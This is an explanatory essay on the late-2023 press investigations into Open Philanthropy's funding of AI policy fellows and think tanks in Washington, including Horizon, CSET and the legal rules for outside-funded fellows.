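# The late-2023 press investigations of effective-altruist funding in Washington AI policy

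## The money and the policy debate before October 2023

In October and December 2023, the American news organisation Politico published investigations into who was paying for expertise on artificial intelligence in Washington. The October story covered the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that places fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies. The December story covered RAND, a think tank that had taken large grants and then, Politico reported, helped to write President Biden's executive order on AI. Open Philanthropy had funded both organisations. It is a foundation with roots in the effective altruism movement, and it mainly spends the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Critics concluded that a small network with an unusual view of AI had bought itself a place in government. Much of the information they cited was already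 public, and some had been for years.

### Effective altruism and its turn to AI

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members try to use evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good. It is also a social scene with an ideology, impartial by its own lights and at times technocratic, as described in Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* (Transformer is a news site about AI, and discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, the name Open Philanthropy took in November 2025.)

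Effective altruists try to choose causes by comparing them, whereas most donors start from a cause they care about. Coefficient Giving (2025) lists the three tests it uses: importance (how many individuals a problem affects, and how badly), neglectedness (how little other donors spend on it) and tractability (how far extra money would help). Lead poisoning does well on all three. It causes around a million deaths a year, philanthropists were spending only $10–15 million a year on it, and blood lead levels in Bangladesh fell by roughly 30 per cent after the food safety authority acted on contaminated turmeric.

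AI passes the same tests for different reasons. Suppose a grant lowers by one in a million the chance of a disaster that would kill all eight billion people alive. The expected saving is 8,000 lives, and far more if future generations count too. Alexander Berger, the foundation's chief executive, explained its early interest in roughly this way in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), saying that the probability was low but the outcome was big enough to justify the attention. AI also looked neglected, because hardly anyone else was funding the field when the foundation started doing so in 2015.

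The weak point is the one-in-a-million figure, which nobody can measure. Coefficient Giving concedes that formal cost-effectiveness analysis is less useful for catastrophic risks, and for those it relies instead on intermediate goals and qualitative comparison. Without trials like those that can support a malaria grant, the case for an AI grant rests largely on the grantmakers' judgement, which is one reason outsiders care who the grantmakers are.

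Only part of the movement made this turn, and most of its money went to other causes. *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife* (Coacci, 2025) lists among the couple's largest grants at least $300 million to the Malaria Consortium and $200 million to Evidence Action, both in global health.

Until November 2022 effective altruism had a second very rich patron, Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. His Future Fund had promised large grants to EA-aligned nonprofits. When FTX collapsed amid fraud, promised money never arrived, and some recipients faced demands to return grants they had already received. The collapse also hurt the movement's reputation, because Bankman-Fried had said he was earning his fortune in order to give it away. His trial opened in New York in the first days of October 2023, so Politico's readers read about effective altruism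 in the same month that witnesses testified about missing customer deposits. In 2026 Berger told Smith that the effective altruism label still carried "a lot of baggage".

FTX also ties the movement to the AI developer Anthropic. Bankman-Fried led Anthropic's second funding round, and the company named two of his FTX associates, Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh, among the other participants. FTX invested $500 million, according to Fortune (2025), and its stake later sold for $884 million, which went towards repaying customers.

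### Catastrophic risk, current harms and licensing

By 2023, people who wanted the government to act on AI disagreed sharply about what it should do first. One camp gave priority to catastrophic risk, the possibility that advanced AI causes mass harm or even human extinction through misuse, accident or its developers' loss of control. In May 2023, hundreds of researchers and executives, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. This camp argued that such a catastrophe could not be undone, so safeguards had to be in place before there was proof that they were needed.

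The other camp gave priority to harms from AI systems already in use, such as bias, loss of privacy and misinformation. Winters (2022) set out this position in *Playing Both Sides*, written for the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, a year and a half before the Politico stories. He argued that federal policy had put the development of AI ahead of protecting people from discriminatory automated decisions, and that Congress should pay for oversight and testing. On this view, AI is already harming people in documented ways, and attention to a hypothetical disaster lets companies avoid responsibility for the products they sell today.

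The two agendas conflict less clearly than the tone of the argument suggested. A duty to test systems before release, or to report incidents, could serve both. But they compete for the time of a small number of congressional staff, and a rule drafted for one may not serve the other. For example, a rule that applies only above a certain amount of computing power will cover the few companies training the largest models but miss a crude program that screens job applicants. By November 2023, critics were naming the funder. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023) reports that some AI experts thought Open Philanthropy's network paid too much attention to long-term risks and too little to harms Washington should already be addressing. A third group, which thought AI should move faster and saw little use in either agenda, had its own reasons to dislike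 the foundation.

The disagreement became concrete over licensing. Most product regulation lets a company build what it likes and holds it responsible afterwards for any harm. Under a licensing law, a company planning a model above some threshold of computing power or capability would first have to show a regulator how it would test and secure the model, and get the regulator's permission. The regulator could refuse permission or later withdraw it. In April 2023 Luke Muehlhauser, who handled AI policy grants at Open Philanthropy, included a licence for developing the most advanced models in a list of tentative policy ideas. In May Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked a Senate subcommittee for an agency that could grant, refuse and withdraw such licences. In September Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a bipartisan framework built around an independent licensing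 body.

Supporters valued licensing because it could stop a dangerous model before anyone built it. Opponents argued that the richest companies could most easily afford a licence, and that requiring permission conflicts with open-source development, where anyone can download and modify a model. Altman's support therefore hurt the idea as much as it helped, because it let opponents describe licensing as a way for the leading companies to keep out competitors. Congress had not passed a licensing law when Politico's first story appeared.

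### What Open Philanthropy paid for

Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation through which Tuna and Moskovitz give. It became a separate organisation in June 2017 (GiveWell 2017) but in practice remained closely tied to Good Ventures. Open Philanthropy's staff investigated and recommended grants, and Good Ventures supplied most of the money. Coefficient Giving has since said that for most of its history it worked mainly as "outsourced staff" for the couple. Press accounts that treat the foundation's money as Moskovitz's are therefore roughly accurate for this period.

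Its largest early investment in Washington was the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University that studies AI and national security. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) puts the foundation's grants to CSET at $97 million between 2019 and 2021. The grant pages give a slightly higher total of $101.92 million. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* lists $55 million over five years to launch the centre, dated January 2019. Good Ventures lists a further $8 million, awarded in January 2021. Open Philanthropy lists another $38.92 million over three years, which Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology* dates to August 2021.

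The lower figure, $97 million, probably comes from CSET itself, which announced that its main funder was adding $42 million to an earlier $55 million. Neither organisation explains the difference between their figures, and it doesn't affect the later argument. The Examiner's description of CSET as "almost entirely" funded by Open Philanthropy is also about right. The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation was another donor, but CSET puts its grant for work on AI and cybersecurity at $5 million over five years.

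In explaining the 2019 grant, the foundation said it thought that national security officials put too much weight on technological superiority, and that racing for it could make accidents and arms races more likely. It wanted officials to have better advice before demand for government action arose. One of CSET's stated goals was to prepare its staff and students for "key roles within the policy community", and CSET later advertised that former employees were working at the National Security Council, the White House science office and in Congress. The foundation's own write-up gives some support to the claim that it meant to put people with a certain outlook near power.

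In the same write-up, Open Philanthropy listed as a risk of the grant that CSET might draw attention to AI too soon and lead to premature regulation, which it thought could be harmful. This does not fit the charge well, because in 2019, at least, the foundation was not funding a think tank in order to get AI regulated. Muehlhauser, who had been the investigator on this grant, included licensing in his 2023 list, so thinking at the foundation changed in those four years.

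Members of CSET's founding team moved among a small group of institutions. Its first director, Jason Matheny, had run the intelligence community's research agency and later went to the White House and then to RAND. Helen Toner, its director of strategy, came from Open Philanthropy. Ben Buchanan, a faculty fellow, later worked on AI policy in the Biden White House.

### The ties to OpenAI and Anthropic

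In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended $30 million for OpenAI, then purely a nonprofit, at $10 million a year for three years. The grant gave Open Philanthropy influence at OpenAI. Holden Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's executive director, joined OpenAI's board and, with one other director, was to oversee its work on safety and governance. Open Philanthropy (2017) said it expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership and little from the extra research its money would fund. It wanted to be close to an organisation that might build transformative AI. Karnofsky stayed on the board until 2021.

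The same page also discloses personal ties. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, two OpenAI researchers, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Later in 2017 the foundation generally stopped including such disclosures in its grant write-ups and removed most of the older ones, but this one stayed up.

The Amodeis later founded Anthropic, where Dario is chief executive and Daniela is president. According to a biography published by the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, Karnofsky is married to Daniela and has financial exposure to both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. He has since joined Anthropic.

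Moskovitz himself invested in Anthropic. When Anthropic (2021) announced its first funding round, of $124 million, on 28 May 2021, it named Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, as the lead investor and Moskovitz among several other participants, without giving individual amounts. The Examiner's description of him as "a major investor" therefore goes further than the announcement, although his stake was reportedly worth about $500 million by 2025. That year he moved it into a nonprofit vehicle, according to the Examiner to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest.

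The ties to OpenAI and Anthropic are often mentioned together in accounts of the foundation, but they raise different concerns. OpenAI received a charitable grant, which brought a seat on a board. Moskovitz invested his own money in Anthropic and stood to profit from it. By the Examiner's dating, he still held that stake personally in October 2023, while the foundation he funded was paying for people who worked on AI policy. That is a conflict of interest in the ordinary sense, whether or not it changed any decision.

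### Earlier stories of the same kind

Politico had already published a similar story on 28 March 2022, reporting that the philanthropy of Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, had indirectly paid the salaries of two employees of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. According to Business Insider's summary of the report, *Ex-Google CEO Eric Schmidt's charity paid salaries of 2 Biden science advisors* (2022), one of them was Marc Aidinoff, by then the office's chief of staff. Becker's Hospital Review's summary, *Ex-Google CEO helped shape Biden’s Science and Technology Office*, says that more than a dozen people in the office had been associates of Schmidt and that the office's former general counsel had raised ethical concerns.

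Schmidt Futures, Eric Schmidt's philanthropic organisation, gave money to a fund at the Federation of American Scientists, a nonprofit, and the federation in turn supported fellows inside federal agencies. Some of these arrangements relied on the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, a 1970 law that lets agencies borrow staff from universities, nonprofits and other governments. Campaign for Accountability's *TTP Report* (December 2022) counted at least 24 fellows placed through a federation programme whose main backers included Schmidt.

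Schmidt had a good deal at stake. Winters listed his holdings in several AI companies, including a defence contractor, and noted that he had chaired the federal commission that urged Congress to spend far more on AI. Schmidt Futures' *Statement on Science Funding* replied that the organisation was one of 20 contributors to the fund, that a neutral party administered the money, and that it had no control over appointments or policies. In an August 2021 email that came out later, a White House official wrote that the Department of Energy had "secured Schmidt Futures as a funding source" for Aidinoff (Grassley 2023, relaying Politico's reporting). That makes the reply harder to accept in full, because it sounds like money for a particular man, though it does not show that Schmidt Futures chose him. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican who has long pursued oversight of federal agencies, sent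 letters asking for records.

Nearly every part of the 2023 controversy is here: a technology fortune, a nonprofit in the middle, fellows at government desks, investments in the industry concerned, and a donor who says he has no say over what the fellows do. Schmidt wanted the United States to build AI faster and outcompete China. Open Philanthropy worried about exactly that kind of race. Since the same complaint fitted both, it cannot depend on effective altruism in particular. (Schmidt, as it happens, also took part in Anthropic's 2021 round.)

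In September 2023 Politico's European edition reported that people and organisations close to effective altruism had gained influence over British AI policy under Prime Minister Rishi Sunak, whose government was preparing an international summit on AI safety for November. Critics in Britain objected that fear of future catastrophe was pushing present harms off the agenda. The first story about Washington followed within weeks.

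## October 2023: the report on fellows in Congress and federal agencies

On 13 October 2023, Brendan Bordelon reported in Politico that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. A link in Miguel (2023), an article in the right-wing magazine The New American, contains the start of Politico's headline, "How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over". TYT (2023), an online news programme, covered the story the day it was published and said the salaries were paid through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, then about a year old. Four days later, the Fortune newsletter *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) gave the fullest second-hand account of where the fellows worked.

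### Where the fellows worked

Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, was running an inquiry into how Congress should regulate AI. His three main partners were Martin Heinrich, a Democrat from New Mexico, and two Republicans, Mike Rounds of South Dakota and Todd Young of Indiana. According to Lazzaro's summary of the story, all three had a funded fellow working on AI or a related subject. So did Richard Blumenthal, the Connecticut Democrat who co-wrote the September licensing framework. Other fellows worked for the House Science Committee and the Senate Commerce Committee, both of which had a part in writing AI rules, and in the Departments of Homeland Security, Defense and State.

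Blumenthal's fellow had worked at OpenAI immediately before coming to Congress. OpenAI's chief executive had also called for licensing, so readers could easily connect the company with the senator's plan. According to Miguel, Bordelon got the detail about the fellow's previous job from the fellow's public biography on Horizon's website.

Open Philanthropy lists the 15 fellows it supported in 2022, the programme's first year, and where each of them worked. The list includes four of the places in Politico's story: Heinrich's office, a subcommittee of Senate Commerce, the Defense Department and the federal cybersecurity agency, which is part of Homeland Security. Fellowships could last two years, so some of these fellows may be among those Bordelon counted in 2023.

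Only five of the 15 fellows on the 2022 list worked in government, two in Congress and three in the executive branch. The other ten went to think tanks and similar nonprofits, including Brookings, the Carnegie Endowment and CSET. Calling this first group "AI fellows" is slightly imprecise, because the fellowship covered biosecurity as well as AI, and at least four of them went to hosts that deal mainly with health or with biological and nuclear threats.

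Lazzaro wrote that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence". "Covertly" seems wrong to me for a programme with public calls for applications and fellows' biographies online, but a visitor meeting a senator's AI adviser would not necessarily have known who paid the adviser's salary.

### How the fellowship works

Open Philanthropy's *Technology Policy Fellowship*, the call for fellows starting in 2023, describes a programme in which applicants chose between the executive branch, Congress and think tanks. They did not need policy experience, and the organisers expected most to have none. The programme was meant to teach people who knew about AI or biotechnology how Washington works.

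Participants heading for the executive branch and think tanks trained part-time for ten weeks, so they could keep their jobs or finish their degrees. They attended two or three evening sessions a week, read and listened to talks for a total of perhaps seven to ten hours, and met in Washington for a weekend at the end. They practised writing for policymakers and learned which institutions did what. Those heading for Congress were paid to train full-time in Washington for three weeks. A partner organisation helped to run that training.

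To be matched with an office, each participant then drew up a shortlist, and staff introduced them to hiring managers, commented on their applications and coached them for interviews. The hosts, not the organisers, decided whom to take. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's co-founder and executive director, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that someone had compared the process to a dating app. Participants had two months to find a place, or three weeks for Congress, and anyone who failed had to leave the programme. All 15 finalists in the first year found a place.

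Fellows and congressional offices chose each other, and a senator's office had to interview a fellow before accepting them. This counts against the claim that a foundation was planting people in Congress, but it is a weaker safeguard than it seems. An office would find it hard to turn down a full-time specialist it didn't have to pay, and it was choosing from a pool that someone else had already selected.

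Once placed, fellows worked full-time for their hosts. In Congress this could mean researching a subject, preparing a member for hearings, drafting legislation and building coalitions to support it. Ordinary congressional staff do the same work, and anyone who does it well will have some influence on policy. Zwetsloot said that the fellow and the host decided what to work on. His examples included auditing AI tools for equity, technology infrastructure in Africa and biotechnology research in Russia. One fellow helped run the health department's programme of free home Covid tests and masks.

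A first placement lasted a year, or six months for junior fellows, who were mostly recent graduates and worked only at think tanks. Both groups could renew for a second term, and fellows could change hosts between terms. For example, Georgetown University's *Horizon Fellow Brian O’Neil (’25) Enters the Policy World* profiles a fellow who was to start at the Council on Strategic Risks, a security think tank, and then move to the executive branch.

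In 2023 most fellows earned $105,000 a year and junior fellows $70,000. Open Philanthropy's call also offered $15,000 a year towards health care, up to $3,000 a year for professional development and $3,000 for moving to Washington. Zwetsloot told the Chronicle that the pay was nowhere near private-sector levels, and that Horizon did not want to pay so much that it attracted people who would never accept a government salary afterwards. He wanted the fellows to stay in public service, which would add to the programme's influence by turning temporary, donor-paid advisers into permanent officials.

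### Open Philanthropy's programme becomes Horizon

Zwetsloot traces the origin to his time at CSET, where he was on the launch team and led research on the AI workforce. Before that, he had finished a doctorate in political science and worked at OpenAI for a few months as a contractor. While helping CSET to recruit in 2019, he kept meeting people who understood the technology well but had never worked in policy. Hiring them was risky, and it was usually easier to teach a policy specialist the basics of AI. He thought government was losing good people as a result, but there were few programmes he could send them to.

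Open Philanthropy, which Zwetsloot knew as CSET's main funder, agreed to try a fellowship. He had no experience running a nonprofit and no legal entity to run the project through, so the foundation housed and funded it until it could operate independently. Open Philanthropy reports giving $2,869,940 to support the 2022 group, or about $191,000 per fellow including programme costs. The money went to the fellows and some of their hosts. Horizon became a separate nonprofit in 2022, with launch grants from Open Philanthropy, and the 2023 fellows started work under its name.

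Zwetsloot told the Chronicle that the relationship had been "really hands-off" from the beginning and that he had run the project independently. He said Horizon took no policy positions and passed none on to its fellows. He also cited a written fundraising policy, under which Horizon will refuse money from a potential donor who seems to want to support the fellowship in order to influence "specific policy outcomes".

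His account is hard to reconcile with how Open Philanthropy introduced the fellowship in 2021. The launch post, *Apply to the new Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship*, appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site. It described the aim as building up the community of people who worked where US policy met the foundation's "longtermism-motivated work". Longtermism is the view that protecting the far future is one of the most important things people can do now, and it is a large part of the argument for prioritizing catastrophic risk. Open Philanthropy would select fellows based on aptitude for policy work, some relevant expertise, and "sufficient alignment with Open Phil's longtermist interests and priorities".

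On the application form, the organisers asked applicants to propose a policy on AI or biosecurity that the US government should pursue, and to explain how their interests and plans aligned with Open Philanthropy's goals. They listed these prompts on the forum, where they answered questions under the name Technology Policy Fellowship. When somebody asked how the fellowship would differ from established ones such as TechCongress, which places technologists in Congress, they replied that the experience would be much the same but the selection would differ, because they were "particularly excited" about people who shared the foundation's focus on the long-term effects of a few technologies.

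Luke Muehlhauser, the program officer, took the questions about Open Philanthropy's vision for the fellowship. He later included licensing in his list of policy ideas. In the discussion *AMA The new Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship*, the organisers described themselves as a team helping the foundation run the fellowship. Under the call for the 2023 group, renewing a fellowship still required the agreement of the foundation, the fellow and the host. In its first year the programme chose people partly for their agreement with the funder, though Zwetsloot may well have managed the daily work without interference.

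The call for 2023 dropped the demand for alignment and asked instead for interest, experience or expertise relevant to the "long-term societal impacts" of AI, biosecurity and related technologies. People could have such an interest without sharing Open Philanthropy's views, though the phrase would still have appealed most to those who shared them. By 2026 Horizon was asking mainly for expertise in a technology, shown through study, research, work or policy writing. Horizon has also said that it does not screen applicants for ideological alignment, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* (2025). That may be true of Horizon today, but it does not describe the programme Horizon grew out of, whose first fellows included one in Heinrich's office.

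The donor rule has the same gap. It would stop a chip company from paying for a fellow to help defeat an export bill. But a donor who just wants more people in government who take catastrophic risk seriously is not seeking a "specific policy outcome" and can give freely. Open Philanthropy's stated aim in 2021 was close to this. Its critics were also worried mostly about who got chosen, which the rule barely addresses.

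### Donors and growth

Lazzaro compared Open Philanthropy's operation with corporate lobbying, on which Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent nearly $69 million in 2022. Horizon spent $2.66 million in its first year as an independent nonprofit, about 4 per cent of that total. The spending comparison understates Horizon's access, because its fellows may work as senators' advisers, with whom lobbyists have to request meetings.

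Zwetsloot said the plan had always been for Open Philanthropy to become one funder among several. In November 2023 the Chronicle named two other funders, the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund and the Maurice Amado Foundation. But Moskovitz and Tuna's Good Ventures gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023, according to the Washington Examiner. That is more than four times what Horizon spent in its first year. Horizon had other donors when the Politico story ran, but it would be an exaggeration to call its funding diversified.

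Horizon's later donors are harder to identify. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which compiles grants from US tax filings, shows $7.5 million from the National Philanthropic Trust and $3.4 million from Vanguard Charitable in 2024. Both run donor-advised funds, in which a donor gives money to a sponsoring charity, takes the tax deduction, and later recommends where the money should go. The tax filing for the grant names the sponsor but not the donor, so the $10.9 million could have come from dozens of people with different politics or from two or three with the same politics. Horizon told the Examiner that its "many donors" span the ideological spectrum, but outsiders cannot check from the filings whether this is true or how strictly Horizon applies its donor rule.

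The programme has grown a good deal. Horizon had placed more than 50 fellows, according to *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, an undated assessment by Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving. All the fellows Founders Pledge interviewed said Horizon had meaningfully affected their decision to enter public service, but the charity was recommending Horizon to donors and so was not a neutral judge. In the call for its 2027 group, reproduced in Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026), Horizon promises new fellows a community of more than 100 current and former fellows. It also says that over 90 per cent of former fellows moved into full-time jobs in policy and government.

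Pay has also gone up. Junior fellows in the 2027 group will get $78,000 and fellows $130,000. A new senior tier, for people with about 12 or more years of experience, starts at $190,000. Horizon expects to place these senior fellows where they can lead teams or advise senior decision-makers. All three tiers also get $17,000 for benefits. The process has hardly changed since 2023. Rutgers University still advertises ten weeks of remote training and one to two years of funding. According to Horizon's call, the host organisation fully supervises and directs a fellow's work. Horizon now also runs an AI Rapid Response Fellowship, a faster route into the executive branch for people who already have professional experience.

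### The step from payments to a shared agenda

Most of Bordelon's reporting about money and jobs is well supported. Open Philanthropy's records show that it paid for the fellowship and list where the first group went, and Zwetsloot confirmed the incubation and the launch grants. The dispute is over what the fellows did once they arrived.

In the passages other outlets quoted, Politico worded this point more carefully than some of the retellings did. It described the fellows as "closely tied to a powerful influence network" and said that the network, rather than the fellows themselves, was pushing Washington to focus on long-term risks. In the same sentence, it reported critics' fears that this would distract Congress from rules that would bind technology companies sooner. TYT quoted a further claim that fellows were "already involved in negotiations" that would shape Congress's plans for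 AI. Congressional advisers normally take part in negotiations, and a fellow can do so without pressing a donor's case.

Other outlets attributed the agenda to the fellows rather than the network. Lazzaro wrote in her own voice that they were "directly influencing AI policy". The Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative news organisation, said they were working in Congress and the agencies to shift policy towards the existential risk of AI. The quoted passages support only the claim that people with a common funder held jobs in which they could have carried out a common plan. A reader of the Daily Caller version would think that Politico had found fellows doing so.

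The inference has some basis. A foundation with firm views about AI had picked its first fellows partly for sharing its priorities, trained them together and helped place them in offices that were writing AI policy. Some of them probably argued for those priorities at work at some point. The organisers also expected the group to stay in touch. According to the 2021 launch post, "continuing social ties" would play an important role for fellows who left government for technology firms or effective altruist organisations.

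Still, shared priorities when fellows were selected are little evidence of what shaped a given memo or bill. Horizon's fellows had gone to nine Republican and six Democratic congressional offices by the time of the Examiner's 2025 article, and to think tanks as politically different as the Heritage Foundation and Brookings. A source close to Horizon told the Examiner that fellows disagreed about effective altruism and export controls, and that some had published essays against the more apocalyptic arguments about AI. This testimony is weak evidence because the source was anonymous and close to the institute, though published essays are easy to check. Showing that fellows steered policy would require evidence from inside the offices of what they advised and whether it changed anything.

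Tim Stretton, who directs congressional oversight work at the watchdog group Project on Government Oversight, made an objection that avoids this problem. He considers it improper for fellows to work on policies in which their funder has an interest, whatever advice they give, so the payments and placements are enough to raise the concern. I think he weakened his objection by describing the fellows as staff whom the AI industry was inserting into Congress. A nonprofit paid them, and the foundation that funded it was not an AI company, although the foundation's main donor still held a personal stake in Anthropic when the story came out.

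## Were the fellowships lawful, unusual or used to steer policy?

The kind of conflict of interest Tim Stretton described can be legal. Whether a fellowship was lawful depends partly on where the fellow worked, because federal agencies and Congress take in outside staff under different rules. Press accounts have sometimes confused the two sets of rules.

### Federal agencies and the Intergovernmental Personnel Act

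In its 2025 article on Horizon, the Washington Examiner wrote that the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA) lets nonprofits pay the salaries of fellows in Congress and the administration. The part about Congress looks wrong. The Act lets a "Federal agency" borrow staff, and the U.S. Code's *Government Organization and Employees* defines that term as executive agencies, military departments, the courts and a few bodies that serve Congress, such as the Library of Congress and the Congressional Budget Office. The definition does not include members' offices or committees. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees the federal workforce, can add "other similar agencies" in the legislative branch, but a senator's personal office has little in common with listed bodies such as the Botanic Garden. The Act could therefore cover a Horizon fellow at the Department of Homeland Security,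 while a fellow in Senator Martin Heinrich's office came under the Senate's own rules.

When an agency borrows staff, the Act sets conditions on both the lender and the person lent. A nonprofit qualifies as a lender if one of its main functions is to provide advice, research, education or similar services to governments, or to universities concerned with public management. The borrowing agency certifies this after reviewing the nonprofit's articles, bylaws and tax status. An organisation that trains people for government could plausibly qualify. An assignment can last two years, and the agency can extend it by up to two more.

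The eCFR's *Temporary Assignments Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA)* also requires the person to have already worked for the lender for at least 90 days in a "career position". A professor on leave can meet this requirement much more easily than someone a nonprofit recruits for a placement. Horizon trained its agency-bound fellows part-time for ten weeks, while many of them still had jobs elsewhere, so it is hard to see how they would have met the requirement by their first day in government. This isn't evidence of a breach, because agencies can bring in outsiders in other ways, such as appointing them special government employees, and another organisation may have been the formal employer. The written agreement for each assignment would settle the matter.

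Under the U.S. Code, the head of the agency must also decide that the work is of "mutual concern" and will benefit both sides. Congress wrote this test for states and cities and later extended the same treatment to nonprofits. Under the IPA, then, the lender is supposed to have an interest in the work, though Stretton regards that interest as the problem. People on these assignments are subject to the criminal conflict-of-interest laws for federal employees, but those laws mainly cover the financial interests of the employee and the employer, and don't cover the beliefs of a foundation that funds the employer.

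Few people see the records of an IPA assignment. The agency, the lending organization and the employee sign an agreement before the assignment starts, and the agency keeps a copy. It sends OPM only the reports that OPM requests. The regulations do not require the agency to publish the agreement or the lending organization to name its donors.

### Who paid Ben Buchanan

The organization that pays an IPA assignee's salary does not always bear the cost. Ben Buchanan, who was not a Horizon fellow, was directing a project on AI and cybersecurity at CSET, the Georgetown think tank, when its founding director, Jason Matheny, hired him under the IPA to help with AI policy at the Biden White House. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and benefits, and the federal government reimbursed the university at the end of each month, according to documents that the Washington Examiner obtained under the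 Freedom of Information Act and described in April 2026.

Georgetown paid Buchanan while he was a White House adviser, but the government reimbursed the university, so taxpayers bore the cost and Georgetown in effect ran the payroll. Without the reimbursements, it would be natural to conclude that Open Philanthropy was paying for the adviser, because the foundation supplied nearly all of CSET's money.

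Buchanan did have a weaker link to Open Philanthropy, which had funded CSET, the centre where he did much of his work on AI. CSET's former director then brought him into government. This connection may have helped his career more than any salary payment could, and it fits the foundation's stated hope that CSET would prepare people for important policy jobs. But helping to build the institution an official comes from is different from paying him while he makes policy.

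The Examiner also noted that Buchanan helped to restrict exports of advanced chips to China, and that Anthropic, in which Dustin Moskovitz had invested, wrote to the Trump administration in 2025 urging it to keep the controls. The policy was already in place by then, so the letter is weak evidence of why officials adopted it. The newspaper conceded that Buchanan's and Matheny's ties to CSET did not mean that its donors dictated their views, since donors often support people who already agree with them. Buchanan told the Examiner that he had strictly followed the law and the ethics rules, and that he took direction only from the president and his senior aides. He had reason to say this whether or not it was true, but the payment records are independent of his account.

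An official wrote of securing Schmidt Futures as a funding source for Marc Aidinoff's position at the White House science office, which points to private money. Senator Ted Cruz, in a letter that the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published, described the IPA as a way for agencies to get talent "at no cost", but he also complained that the National Science Foundation had asked for money to help support 1,630 IPA positions. Agencies pay for some of these people and outside organisations pay for others, so showing that a donor funded a particular official requires the agreement or the payment records.

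### The rules in Congress

The House generally bans private support for its official work. In 1977 a commission concluded that the House should not let companies, business people or anyone else pay for its business, according to a letter reprinted in the House Ethics Committee's *House Ethics Manual* (2022). An ethics panel then decided that donated labour was no different from donated money, but made an exception for fellowships that mainly educate the fellow and do not give "undue advantage to special interest groups".

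The House Ethics Committee defines a fellow as someone on an established mid-career programme who still draws their usual pay from a sponsoring employer. A scientist on a year's leave from a laboratory fits this better than a Horizon fellow, whose salary starts with the programme. But the committee's examples of acceptable arrangements include a visiting fellow who lives on a stipend from an educational programme, so the difference probably does not matter in law. Horizon fellows easily meet the Senate Ethics Committee's (2021) definition, under which a fellow can be anyone who receives a fellowship from an outside body such as a foundation.

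Horizon's fellowships do not clearly meet the requirement that a fellowship be mainly educational. Fellows learn how Washington works, but Horizon told the Examiner that it "helps policymakers access deeply needed technical talent", which is a benefit to the office. In the Senate, the senator who gets the fellow's help at no charge decides whether the programme is mainly educational, so a strict reading is unlikely.

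Both chambers also limit what fellows may work on. House offices should not give a fellow duties that bring "any direct or indirect benefit to the sponsoring organization" or to anyone else with whom the fellow is affiliated, apart from adding to the fellow's knowledge. In one of the House committee's examples, a scientist still paid by a drug company may work for the Science Committee if she avoids legislation that would directly benefit the company. The Senate bars fellows from working on issues related to the interest of the "company or industry providing such funding", as quoted in *Congress (Still) Fails to Enforce Ethics Rules for Fellows* from the Project on Government Oversight (POGO), where Stretton works.

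These limits are easy enough to apply to a drug company, whose products a law could make more valuable. Horizon has no such product, and Open Philanthropy was giving its money away. If a donor's satisfaction at seeing its cause advance counted as a benefit, a cancer charity could not sponsor a fellow who worked on health. Moskovitz's personal stake in Anthropic is a harder case, because a licensing law could have raised or lowered its value. But he funded the foundation that funded Horizon, and neither chamber's wording clearly covers a financial interest that far removed from the fellow.

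The congressional fellowships were therefore a lawful kind of arrangement, and no public evidence shows that a Horizon fellow or host broke the rules on duties. This is only a limited defence, because the rules barely address the critics' complaint.

### What the public could find out

The Senate requires more disclosure than the House. Rule 41, printed in the U.S. Senate's *United States Senate Manual, 116th Congress*, requires anyone who works full-time for the Senate for more than 90 days in a year on outside pay to agree in writing to follow its code of conduct. The supervisor must also report the source and amount of a fellow's pay at the start of the fellowship, every quarter and at the end. The form for this, the Senate Ethics Committee's *Supervisor's Report on Individuals Who Perform Senate Services* (2025), is a public record with a space for the sponsoring organisation but none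 for its donors. A correctly completed form for Richard Blumenthal's fellow would have listed Horizon and the salary but not Open Philanthropy.

Highly paid fellows must also file personal financial disclosures. The pay threshold in 2021 was $132,552, above the $105,000 that most Horizon fellows earned in 2023.

The House had no equivalent. A fellowship sponsor should be willing to confirm its role in writing, but neither the fellow nor the office had to report who was paying. Stretton told a House committee during the pandemic, in *POGO Calls on Congress to Add Safeguards to Congressional Fellowship Programs*, that the House kept no records on fellows at all. There would therefore have been no form to look up for a Horizon fellow on the House Science Committee.

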